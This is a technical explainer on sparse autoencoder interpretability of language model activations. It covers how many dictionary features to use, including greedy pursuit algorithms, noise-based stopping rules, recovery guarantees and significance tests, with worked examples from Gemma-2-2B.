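# How Many Features to Use When Explaining a Single Model Activation

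## Explaining one activation as a short sum of features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. One standard method rewrites the list from a single point in the model's computation as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large catalogue. Ideally, a person can name each pattern, such as "Byzantine Empire" or "meningitis symptoms".

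The method doesn't determine how many features the sum should contain, so a person or a rule has to decide. A sum of three features is easy to read but may leave out something important, while a sum of two thousand can reproduce the activation almost exactly but is too long to read in practice. The choice matters most when someone is checking a model for dangerous behaviour, because they won't see what the sum leaves out.

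### Activations and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or, in a vision model, for one image patch. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, researchers often take activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each residual stream activation has n = 2304 numbers.

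Reading those coordinates one at a time mostly fails, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which the model encodes more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space with n coordinates can hold only n directions at exact right angles. But *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which proposes a new way of extracting features, cites a mathematical result under which the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

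The overlaps have a cost, and it depends on how many concepts are present at once. Suppose an activation x is a sum of directions d_j of length 1, each with a strength z_j. Measuring how much of direction d_i is in x gives

d_i · x = z_i + Σ z_j (d_i · d_j), summed over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the right answer and the rest is crosstalk. If 20 concepts are present at strength 1 and every overlap has size 0.05, the crosstalk reaches 0.95 when all the overlaps have the same sign, and is typically about 0.22 when their signs are random. With 150 concepts and random signs, it is typically about 0.61. So superposition works only if few concepts are present at a time, which is the theoretical reason to expect that a short sum exists.

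That reasoning is reasonable but unproven. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". It notes that a coordinate can respond to unrelated things even when the model has enough coordinates to represent each thing separately. Some concepts also seem to have a more complicated structure than a single direction, the standard example being the days of the week. A list of directions, of any length, may be the wrong kind of description for those concepts.

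### The sparse autoencoder

To write an activation as a sum of directions, someone first has to find the directions. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on millions of activations from one place in a model. It has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for every direction:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b and b_enc are learned constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths that remain:

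x̂ = Σ z_j d_j + b, so that x ≈ Σ z_j d_j + b.

Each direction d_j is a feature, and the full set of p features is the dictionary. The constant b is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input and does not count as a feature. The residual, r = x − x̂, is the difference between the activation and the sum, and is unrelated to the residual stream. The number of non-zero strengths for one activation is k, and L0 is the average of k over a dataset.

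Training adjusts the weights to make the squared length of the residual small, under a penalty or hard limit on the number of non-zero strengths. This constraint is essential because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches n, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They also note that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by holding a separate entry for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. Neither a small residual nor a small k is evidence of a good explanation on its own.

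Training produces features without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual way to label them, which is to collect texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, then ask a language model what the strong ones have in common. Researchers can check a label by asking a model to mark the concept in texts and comparing its marks with the feature's actual values. Even a feature that passes this check is only a candidate concept. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

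SAEs are also less well regarded than they once were. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts chosen in advance. They argue that SAEs remain especially useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. If they are right, the number of features in the sum matters more, because a reader without a list of expected concepts can't easily notice when one is missing.

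### Training sparsity, selected count and displayed count

People use "sparsity" for three different numbers, and a finding about one often does not carry over to the others.

Training sparsity is the number of features an SAE may use per activation while it learns its dictionary. It affects which directions the SAE learns, so changing it requires retraining and produces a different dictionary.

The selected count is the number of features, k, used to explain one activation with a finished dictionary. It can differ a lot from the training sparsity. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced SAEs that share one feature budget across a whole batch of activations during training. They found that one of these SAEs had a single active feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. An analyst can also override the SAE's own rule for selecting features.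 Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, keep only the k strongest features when they evaluate an SAE, whether or not it was trained that way.

Overriding the trained number of features has limits, though. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with a fixed k, then varied the count. Reconstruction error kept falling for counts slightly above the trained k, but got substantially worse as they added more features. The model's predictions degraded less. So adding features can increase the residual if the encoder's strengths stay the same.

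The displayed count is the number of features shown to the reader. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how a small model chooses between singular and plural verbs, using features from many layers and token positions. They set a high cutoff for importance to keep the annotation manageable. This left 86 items to label, which together accounted for only 0.21 of the model's performance on the task. A lower cutoff would have accounted for more of the performance but left more items to label.

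Most stopping rules from statistics and signal processing determine the selected count. With a fixed dictionary, a tolerance on the residual, a significance test for the next feature, an information criterion or a description-length score can each determine k for a single activation. Averaged over a dataset, a description length can also compare SAEs with different training sparsities. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the rules built into SAEs, restrict the features available during training and later determine the selected count for each new input. A cap on the length of a list, or a cutoff chosen for the annotator's sake, determines the displayed count. It is easy to confuse the displayed count with the selected count, as an auditor does when reading the top ten of sixty selected features and then quoting the accuracy of all sixty.

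### Faithfulness, completeness and legibility

Faithfulness is how well the model's behaviour survives when researchers replace the activation with its explained part and let the rest of the model run. The usual score is a fraction:

faithfulness = (m(explained) − m(baseline)) / (m(original) − m(baseline))

where m measures performance and the baseline is a run with the activation wiped out, for instance set to zero or to its average. A score of 1 means that the explained part does as well as the original.

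The choice of baseline can make an explanation look much better than it is. Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The reconstructions scored 98.2% against a baseline of zeros, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The score was so high because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The 10% figure seems much more informative than the 98.2%.

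An explanation is complete to the extent that it includes everything that matters to the behaviour. The classic example involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, but the same logic applies to features. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model GPT-2 small finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that don't normally do this took over. An account that omits these backup heads could reproduce the model's normal answer but would wrongly predict the effect of removing the main ones. Their full account, with 26 heads, improved on a simpler one that was already faithful, but it still failed their hardest tests.

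Papers define "completeness" differently. Marks and colleagues measure it by running the model on everything outside the explanation, so the ideal score is 0. *RelP* (2025), a later method for tracing features, follows the same convention. Barez and colleagues use the term for the performance recovered by a reconstruction, which others would call faithfulness. A high completeness score can therefore mean nearly opposite things in two papers.

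Legibility is how easily and correctly a reader, human or model, can understand the listed features. Correct understanding matters as much as ease. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated grader gave the label "stop" a high score because it covered every case in which the feature was active, even though it also covered many cases in which the feature was inactive. A reader would easily understand that label but would wrongly expect the feature to be active whenever "stop" appears.

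Adding a feature to an explanation can improve one of these qualities and worsen another. Suppose a model scores "Mary" 3 units higher than "John", and three features in the activation contribute +3, +1 and −1 to that difference, with their effects adding up. An explanation containing only the +3 feature gives the right difference and is perfectly faithful, but it omits two features that matter. Adding the +1 feature makes the explanation more complete but less faithful, because the difference becomes 4. Adding the −1 feature makes it faithful again, but the explanation now has three features instead of one.

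The same case shows a weakness in scoring completeness by running only what was left out. The one-feature explanation leaves out the +1 and −1 features, which cancel, so it gets a perfect score of 0. Real models also contain opposing contributions like these. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads that reliably push against the correct name.

Evidence from trained SAEs also suggests a tension, although it concerns training sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made features harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens, but made single features better at predicting known properties of a text, such as its sentiment. The improvement in prediction reversed once L0 got close to n. The best number of features can therefore depend on the purpose.

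### A running example from Gemma-2-2B

In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with a dictionary of p = 16,384 features, or about seven per activation coordinate. Their BatchTopK results serve as an example. The share of variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the residuals' total squared length to the activations' total squared distance from their average.

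| L0 | Share of variance explained | Share left in the residual | Gain per added feature since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 0.831 | 0.169 | – |
| 38.3 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.0014 |
| 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.0007 |
| 150.6 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 0.0003 |

About 20 features out of 16,384 account for 83% of the variance. Each doubling after that adds between two and three percentage points, so the gain per extra feature roughly halves each time. The bottom row uses nearly eight times as many features as the top row and leaves a bit over two fifths less variance unexplained. No row is an obvious place to stop. A further SAE with an L0 of about 302 explained 92.8% of the variance, and the curve was still rising.

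These figures are dataset averages from four separately trained SAEs, each with its own dictionary, so the features in the first row need not appear in the second. Treating the figures as one activation's explanation growing from 19 features to 151 is inaccurate, and useful only for showing the arithmetic of the stopping rules. A real path through a single dictionary could be steeper or flatter, and it would vary from token to token.

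Variance explained also doesn't measure any of the three qualities defined above. It weights every part of the activation equally, whether or not the model uses it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that later layers amplified reconstruction errors less than earlier layers did in Meta's Llama-3-8B, while the layer made much less difference in GPT-2 small. The unexplained 9.6% in the bottom row could be harmless noise, or it could contain what an auditor was looking for.

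## Adding features one at a time until the residual is small

Suppose an analyst has a finished dictionary and wants the k features that rebuild one activation most accurately. The only sure method is to try every combination, but a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 7 × 10¹¹ sets of three and about 8 × 10⁶⁵ sets of twenty. Amiraz, Krauthgamer and Nadler (2019) note in *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise* that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always works probably doesn't exist. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

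Choosing the best k features is difficult because features overlap. If they were all at right angles, the analyst could compute d_j · x for each one and keep the k features with the largest values. But when there are more features than coordinates, they cannot all be at right angles, and the best pair of features may not include the best single feature.

In practice people use greedy algorithms, which add whichever feature looks best at each step and never take it back.

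### Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit

The simplest greedy algorithm is matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. It assumes that every feature has length 1.

1. Set the residual r equal to the activation, minus the constant b.
2. Compute d_j · r for every feature and pick the one with the largest absolute value.
3. Add that feature to the sum with strength d_j · r, and subtract the same amount from r.
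4. Check the stopping rule, and return to step 2 if it isn't met.

Each round reduces the squared length of the residual by (d_j · r)², so the error never rises. The new residual is at right angles to the feature just picked. Given enough rounds, the residual shrinks to the part of the activation that no combination of features can represent. *From Flat to Hierarchical* credits this result to Mallat and Zhang.

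The weakness is that subtracting a later feature can put some of an earlier one back into the residual. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) fixes this by recomputing the strengths of all the chosen features after each pick to make the residual as short as possible. The residual is then at right angles to every chosen feature, so OMP never picks the same one twice. Refitting also prevents an extra feature from making the reconstruction worse, which can happen with the strengths an SAE encoder assigns.

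A small example shows both algorithms at work. Take four features in three dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₄ = (0, 0, 1).

The activation x = (5, 5, 0.5) is 5d₁ + 5d₂ plus a little noise in the third coordinate, so the correct features are d₁ and d₂. The inner products of x with the four features are 5, 5, 7 and 0.5, so both algorithms wrongly start with d₃. This leaves the residual r = (0.8, −0.6, 0.5), whose inner products with the features are 0.8, −0.6, 0 and 0.5. Both algorithms therefore add d₁ next, and then they diverge.

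| Features | Matching pursuit | Length of r | Orthogonal matching pursuit | Length of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7d₃ | 1.12 | 7d₃ | 1.12 |
| 2 | 7d₃ + 0.8d₁ | 0.78 | 6.25d₃ + 1.25d₁ | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7d₃ + 0.8d₁ − 0.6d₂ | 0.50 | 6.25d₃ + 1.25d₁ + 0.5d₄ | 0 |

OMP reaches the noise level with two features, while matching pursuit needs three. But OMP's two features are d₃ and d₁, and the activation contains no d₃. The correct pair, d₁ and d₂, leaves exactly the same residual, so a rule based only on the residual cannot distinguish the two explanations, and neither could an exhaustive search.

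Matching pursuit also allows negative strengths, such as the −0.6 here, while most SAEs don't. The MP-SAE in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a kind of SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder.

### Three stopping rules

The algorithms do not specify when to stop adding features. *Support Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit in the Presence of Noise* (Wang, 2015) lists three popular stopping rules, which differ mainly in what the analyst has to know beforehand.

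**Fixed k** means stopping after k features. This is the natural choice if the analyst knows how many features are present, or if the reader only has time for ten. Usually nobody knows the true number. A fixed k also gives simple inputs too many features and complex ones too few, an objection that Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) raise in *AdaptiveK*.

**Residual norm.** The analyst stops adding features when the length of the residual, ‖r‖, falls below a tolerance. This rule assumes that the activation is a sum of a few true features plus noise, x = Σ z_j d_j + w. Once the explanation contains all the true features, only noise remains, so the analyst sets the tolerance to the expected length of the noise.

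**Maximum correlation.** This rule stops adding features when |d_j · r| is below a cutoff for every feature in the dictionary. (The inner product d_j · r is called a correlation in signal processing.) The residual may still be long, but no single feature accounts for an unusual amount of it.

In the example, OMP stops after two features under either residual-based rule if the cutoff is 0.6. If the cutoff is 0.4, it also adds d₄, which is pure noise. So both rules require the analyst to know how large the noise is.

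A language model's activations contain no measurement noise in the usual sense. Apart from rounding, the same text produces the same numbers every time, so w has to stand for whatever the dictionary does not describe. The formulas below assume that this remainder resembles random noise, and a later section examines the evidence for that assumption.

### Cutoffs for Gaussian noise of known size

Suppose each coordinate of w is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Kallummil and Kalyani (2017), in *Tuning Free Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, give the standard cutoffs, with natural logarithms throughout:

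‖r‖ < σ√(n + 2√(n log n)) for the residual-norm rule, and

max |d_jᵀr| < σ√(2 log p) for the maximum-correlation rule.

The residual-norm cutoff is based on the sum of the squares of n normal variables, ‖w‖²/σ², which has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). Adding 2√(n log n) to the mean puts the cutoff √(2 log n) standard deviations above it, and the chance of a normal variable landing that far out is below 1/n. With Gemma-2-2B's 2304 coordinates, pure noise has a typical length of 48σ and the cutoff is 50.7σ, which noise alone exceeds less than once in 2,000 activations. *Complex Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Its Exact Recovery Conditions* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2012) uses the same argument to treat Gaussian noise as "essentially bounded".

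The maximum-correlation cutoff comes from asking how large the biggest of p accidental matches is likely to be. For a feature of length 1, d_j · w is normal with standard deviation σ. The chance that its absolute value exceeds tσ is at most

2 / (t√(2π)) · e^(−t²/2).

With p features, the chance that at least one exceeds tσ is at most p times the chance that any given one does. Setting t = √(2 log p) makes e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/p, which cancels the factor p and leaves a bound of 1/√(π log p).

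For 16,384 features, the standard cutoff is 4.4σ, which is fairly lenient because up to 18% of activations could gain a feature from noise alone. Amiraz and colleagues use a more general cutoff, σ√(2(1 + α) log p), where a larger α is stricter. Setting α = 0.5 raises the cutoff to 5.4σ and lowers that bound to about 0.1%. The standard cutoff rises slowly with dictionary size, reaching only 5.8σ at 16 million features.

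The two rules can disagree badly when n is large. If the explanation lacks one true feature of strength s, at right angles to the features already chosen, the squared length of the residual grows by s². The residual-norm cutoff leaves room for an extra 267σ², so that rule will usually stop without the feature unless s is above about 16σ, whereas the maximum-correlation rule starts to pick it up at around 4.4σ. If 400 features of strength σ are missing instead, they typically push the residual over its length cutoff, so the residual-norm rule keeps adding features, but each one is far too weak for the maximum-correlation rule to pick up.

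An auditor looking for one specific hidden concept should therefore prefer the maximum-correlation rule, at least if the noise model is roughly right.

### Coherence and recovery guarantees

Stopping at the right moment doesn't help if the algorithm has picked the wrong features, as it did in the example. The standard guarantees against this use the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two features:

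μ = max |d_i · d_j| over all i ≠ j.

If there is no noise and μ < 1/(2k − 1), OMP finds the k true features in exactly k steps. Fan and colleagues show why the first pick is correct. Let z₁ be the strength with the largest magnitude. The inner product of its feature with x has magnitude at least |z₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ), because each of the other k − 1 features can subtract at most |z₁|μ. A false feature can overlap with all k true ones, so its inner product has magnitude at most k|z₁|μ. OMP therefore picks a true feature first if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. In the example k = 2, so μ would have to be below 1/3, but the overlap between d₂ and d₃ is 0.8.

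This condition is very hard to meet for a dictionary the size of an SAE's. Amiraz and colleagues cite a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary, √((p − n)/(n(p − 1))), which is 0.0193 for p = 16,384 and n = 2304. Even if a dictionary of this size reached that limit, the guarantee would cover at most 26 features. In the table of Gemma-2-2B results, only the row with about 20 features could qualify. A single pair of features with an overlap of 0.5, such as a broad concept and a narrower version of it, would reduce the guarantee to k = 1.

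That guarantee covers the worst case, but typical combinations of features can be much easier to recover. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Fletcher and Rangan, 2011) analysed dictionaries of random directions and showed that, for large problems with little noise, OMP almost always succeeds if n is somewhat above 2k log(p − k). With Gemma's numbers, this gives a k of about 118. The paper's simulations were much smaller, with 100 features. At the n given by the formula, OMP made a mistake 3 to 5% of the time without noise, and 15 to 20% of the time when the signal had 100 times the power of the noise.

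SAE features are not random directions, so we can't rely on the figure of 118 for them either. One would have to test a trained dictionary to find where it falls between these extremes.

### How strong a true feature must be

Noise can reduce the inner product of a true feature and increase that of a false one, so the true feature needs some strength to spare. For the residual-norm rule with noise no longer than B, Fan and colleagues quote the condition

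|z_j| > 2B / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

for every true feature. Amiraz and colleagues prove a condition for the maximum-correlation rule:

|z_j| ≥ σ(1 + √β)√(2(1 + α) log p) / (1 − (2k − 1)μ), where k = p^β.

In (1 + √β), the 1 covers the largest accidental boost among the p features in the dictionary, and the √β covers the largest accidental reduction among the k true ones. The reduction is smaller because there are fewer true features. The denominator accounts for overlap, and the required strength rises sharply as the denominator approaches zero.

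With a nearly ideal dictionary (μ = 0.02, p = 16,384) and the stricter cutoff of 5.4σ, each of 10 true features needs a strength of about 13σ for OMP to find them all and stop with at least 90% probability. With 20 true features, the required strength rises to about 38σ. The residual-norm condition for 10 features is about 164σ, too high for the guarantee to be of much use.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so OMP may well recover weaker features. But when k is small, the maximum-correlation condition can't be loosened much. Amiraz and colleagues constructed dictionaries on which OMP almost always fails if the weakest feature is somewhat below the required strength, and random dictionaries behaved similarly in their simulations. Chi and Calderbank (2012) also found, in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, that success depends critically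 on the strength of the weakest true feature relative to the noise.

Wang proves that OMP needs a signal with more than k times the power of the noise to recover every possible combination of k features exactly. If the SAE residual counts as noise, the signal in the Gemma-2-2B table is about 5 times as powerful as the noise at 20 features and about 9 times as powerful at 151, both far short of k. In that case, OMP shouldn't be expected to identify the exact set of features at these counts. Wang also shows that OMP can still get most of the set right under suitable conditions on the dictionary, with fewer errors when the true features have similar strengths.

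### Activations that are only approximately sparse

The theory so far assumes that k features are present and the rest are absent. An activation might instead contain a few strong features, more medium ones and many weak ones. Then there is no true k to find. Wang suggests counting the weak features as part of the noise and asking only whether OMP recovers the strong ones.

This makes the answer depend heavily on σ. Suppose the features barely overlap and the j-th feature has strength 100σ/j, so the strengths are 100σ, 50σ, 33σ and so on. The standard 4.4σ cutoff keeps 22 features. If the analyst halves the estimate of σ, the cutoff keeps 45 features for the same activation.

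Weak features also differ from random noise because they lie along directions in the dictionary. Lowering the cutoff keeps finding more of them, and many may be real. The reason to stop is then that later picks are less reliable. Fletcher and Rangan point out that stopping before the true k can improve the overall estimate, because it misses some small features but avoids adding wrong or very noisy ones.

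### Applying the rules to Gemma-2-2B

The SoftSAE averages for Gemma-2-2B illustrate how much the choice of rule matters. A fixed k selects a row. Adding features until only 15% of the variance is unexplained takes between about 19 and 38 features, and continuing to 10% takes between about 76 and 151. Interpolating gives roughly 32 and 133 features, so tightening the tolerance by five percentage points makes the explanation about four times as long.

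The Gaussian cutoffs require σ, which is unknown. Kallummil and Kalyani call estimating it "extremely difficult" when features outnumber coordinates, and the next section covers rules that work without it. One could estimate σ from the table by assuming that the residual in the 151-feature row, 9.6% of the variance, is all noise. Dividing that by the 2304 coordinates gives a σ² of 0.0042% of the variance.

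The residual-norm rule then stops between 76 and 151 features, when the unexplained share of the variance drops below 10.7%. The maximum-correlation rule requires each new feature to remove at least 2σ² log p, or about 0.08% of the variance. The average gain per feature is 0.14% between 20 and 38 features and 0.07% between 38 and 76, so this rule probably stops between 38 and 76. Although both rules use the same σ, their feature counts differ by roughly a factor of two or more.

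The choice of row is also circular, because the residual-norm rule stops a little before whichever row the analyst picks. It stops before 20 features if the analyst treats the residual in the 20-feature row as the noise, and between 151 and 302 if the analyst uses the residual of the SAE with 302 features.

### Tolerances set as a share of variance

Stopping when the residual falls below a fixed percentage of the activation's size, such as 10%, doesn't require knowing σ. But unlike the Gaussian cutoffs, this rule doesn't compare the residual with what noise would produce, so meeting it doesn't show whether the residual still contains a real feature.

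Two activations can have the same noise but different lengths, say 10 and 100. A tolerance of 10% of the squared length allows a squared residual of 10 in the short one and 1,000 in the long one, so the explanation of the long one could omit a feature of strength 20, twice the length of the short activation. In the four-feature example, a 5% tolerance stops the search after one pick, which explains 97.5% of the squared length. The only feature listed is then d₃, which isn't in the activation.

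Yang and de Hoog (2013) come closest to a principled percentage in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Thresholding and its Application in Compressive Sensing*. Their algorithm stops when the residual's length falls to a share t of the signal's length, and they derive a range for t from the coherence and k. They show that the algorithm picks correct features over k steps, but it can stop sooner if a feature is weak. With two perpendicular features of strengths 1 and 0.001, the first pick leaves only 0.1% of the length, so the algorithm would omit the weaker feature for almost any t in their range.

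The percentage can also mislead readers about how much of the activation's content remains unexplained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few coordinates take enormous values. These values can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so it explains a high percentage of the total variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

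If the dominant direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it with negligible error, then

unexplained share outside that direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁).

Delisle and Tan measured w₁ = 0.78 for Gemma-2-2B, which multiplies the unexplained share by about 4.6. On their activations, a 10% tolerance would accept an explanation that misses 46% of what lies outside the dominant direction. That factor may not apply to the SoftSAE table, because w₁ depends on which tokens the dataset includes. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced w₁ from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed it in Qwen. Applying the tolerance only outside the dominant direction would fix this distortion, but 10% would still be arbitrary.

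The same percentage tolerance also gives different feature counts in different parts of one model. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* lists SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that use 40 features on average. They explain 92% of the variance at layer 0 but 86% at layer 1, so an average of 40 features meets a 10% tolerance at layer 0 and fails it at layer 1. At layer 12, the public SAE catalogue Neuronpedia lists an SAE with 16,384 features that explains only 75% of the variance, so the average explanation using the features that SAE selects fails even the 15% tolerance.

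## Testing whether the next feature is more than chance

The stopping rules so far either require σ or don't account for how much an irrelevant feature could improve the fit by chance. Statisticians face a similar problem in regression when they choose which of many candidate predictors to include.

To use regression methods, the analyst has to treat one activation as a regression dataset. In a medical study, each row is a patient, and the predictors might be age and weight. Here the rows are the n coordinates of the activation and the predictors are the features, so Gemma-2-2B gives 2304 rows and 16,384 predictors. The formulas carry over unchanged, but the usual assumption that the rows have independent errors is much harder to defend for coordinates of a single vector than for patients.

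### Why the ordinary test fails after a search

The textbook test for one extra predictor measures how much it shrinks the squared residual, in units of the noise:

R = (‖r_{k−1}‖² − ‖r_k‖²) / σ².

If the feature is irrelevant and the analyst named it in advance, R behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An R above 3.84 is therefore significant at the 5% level.

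But OMP picks the best match from 16,384 features instead of testing one chosen in advance. If none of the features is present, about 819 will still pass at the 5% level. If their accidental matches are roughly independent, the best match typically has an R of about 17. The test would therefore accept a spurious feature almost every time.

The problem appears even with only 10 candidates. In *A significance test for the lasso*, Lockhart, Taylor and colleagues (2013) simulated 100 observations with 10 irrelevant, orthogonal predictors. The best of the 10 passed a test at the 5% level about 39% of the time.

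Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates fixes this, but the result is just a slightly stricter maximum-correlation cutoff, about 4.7σ, and it still requires a value for σ.

### Residual ratio thresholding

Kallummil and Kalyani (2018), in *Signal and Noise Statistics Oblivious Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, remove σ by comparing each residual with the one before it:

RR(k) = ‖r_k‖ / ‖r_{k−1}‖.

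A ratio of 0.9 means that the k-th feature removed 10% of the residual's length, or 19% of its squared length.

Suppose the first k − 1 picks already include every true feature, so only Gaussian noise is left, and consider one irrelevant feature named in advance. Adding it splits the squared residual into two independent parts. The part it removes is σ² times a chi-squared variable with 1 degree of freedom, and the part it leaves is σ² times one with n − k degrees of freedom. Therefore

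RR(k)² = χ²(n−k) / (χ²(n−k) + χ²(1)).

The σ² cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the ratio. The ratio follows a Beta distribution with parameters (n − k)/2 and 1/2.

The threshold Γ(k) then corrects for the search. Its square is the value that this Beta variable falls below with probability

α / (k_max · (p − k + 1)),

where α is the error rate the analyst will accept, p − k + 1 is the number of features still available, and k_max is the number of steps. Adding up the small probabilities over all available features and all steps gives at most α.

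The analyst runs OMP for k_max steps, by default about n/2, and keeps every feature up to the last step at which RR(k) ≤ Γ(k). Using the last such step keeps a strong feature even if a weak one was selected before it.

For Gemma-2-2B, k_max is 1152. With α = 0.05, a new feature must remove at least 1.5% of the squared residual. An irrelevant feature chosen in advance removes 0.04% on average, and the best of 16,384 irrelevant features typically removes about 0.7%. The choice of α hardly changes the threshold. Kallummil and Kalyani tested 1/√n and 1/log n, which here give error rates of 2% and 13% and thresholds of 1.6% and 1.4%.

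### What the guarantee covers

Kallummil and Kalyani prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, no step passes the threshold after the last true feature has entered. This holds for any σ and any dictionary, but it doesn't rule out wrong picks before that point.

In the four-feature example from the previous section, OMP wrongly starts with d₃. With only three coordinates, the thresholds are very strict, and no step passes at α = 0.05. When no step passes, the method raises α until one does. Here that happens at about 0.10, and the method returns d₃ alone.

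Finding exactly the right features requires more. The noise must be weak compared with the weakest true feature, and the dictionary must satisfy

δ_{k+1} < 1/√(k + 1),

where k is the true number of features. The constant δ_j measures how far any combination of up to j features can depart from behaving as if they were at right angles. OMP needs the same condition even when it knows the true k. Like the coherence condition, it is hard to meet when features overlap: one pair with an overlap of 0.5 limits the guarantee to two features.

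At Gemma's dimensions, though, not knowing σ lowers the maximum noise level at which the guarantee holds by at most 0.4%, compared with OMP with a known k or σ.

Kallummil and Kalyani tested residual ratio thresholding in four simulated experiments of 100 trials each, with 128 or 200 observations and 256 to 900 features, six of them true. It performed almost identically to OMP set to stop at six features, differing in a single trial, and it produced no false positives. The residual-norm rule did worse even though it was given σ, because it consistently missed true features.

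However, these conditions were favourable because all six true features had the same strength, roughly 8σ to 10σ, and there were no additional weak features.

*Signal and Noise Statistics Oblivious Sparse Reconstruction using OMP/OLS* (Kallummil and Kalyani, 2017) describes a simpler variant that stops where the ratio is smallest, so it needs no α. Unequal strengths are a bigger problem for this variant, which performs worse when the strongest true feature is much stronger than the weakest. If the strengths of an activation's features decline gradually, it would probably stop after the first one or two.

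### Replacing noise with random directions

The derivation assumes random noise, which a language model's activation doesn't have. But the same Beta distribution appears if the residual is fixed and the feature is random. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of this fact to study newly initialised SAEs. In that version, the inner product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector μ is roughly normal, with variance ‖μ‖²/n.

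A feature that passes residual ratio thresholding on a single activation fits the residual better than the best of 16,384 random directions probably would, even after allowing for 1152 attempts. This interpretation seems more accurate than treating the unexplained part of the activation as noise.

The rule is strict when applied to the SoftSAE averages. At 20 features, 16.9% of the variance is unexplained, so the next feature must remove at least 0.26% of the variance. The average gain per feature between 20 and 38 features is only 0.14%, which suggests that the rule stops before 20. The maximum-correlation rule, with σ taken from the 151-feature row, stopped between 38 and 76 features.

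Part of the difference comes from the correction for 1152 steps. The rest comes from measuring each feature against everything still unexplained, which includes other real features, so a hundred modest features can keep one another from being detected.

Random directions may also be too weak a baseline. An SAE learns features that point in directions where activations tend to vary, and residuals probably vary more in some directions than others. If features and residuals were both effectively confined to the same 500 of the 2304 dimensions, irrelevant features would match residuals far better by chance, and the required share would have to rise from 1.5% to about 7%.

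### The lasso covariance test

Lockhart and colleagues developed a test for another way of adding features, the lasso. It chooses strengths z to minimise

½‖x − Σ z_j d_j‖² + λ Σ |z_j|.

When λ is very large, every strength is zero. As λ falls, features enter one at a time, at values λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. (A feature can also leave again if the features overlap.) For features at right angles, the λ at which a feature enters is just the size of its inner product with x, and the test statistic is

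T_k = λ_k (λ_k − λ_{k+1}) / σ².

T depends on both the winner's size and its lead over the runner-up. If all the true features have already entered, the next T is approximately exponential with mean 1 when p is large, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, is e^(−T). Searching for the best feature exaggerates the winner's strength, but the lasso shrinks that strength towards zero, and the two effects balance.

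In data from 67 men with prostate cancer, the ordinary test would have admitted four of the eight predictors at the 5% level, while the covariance test admitted one or perhaps two.

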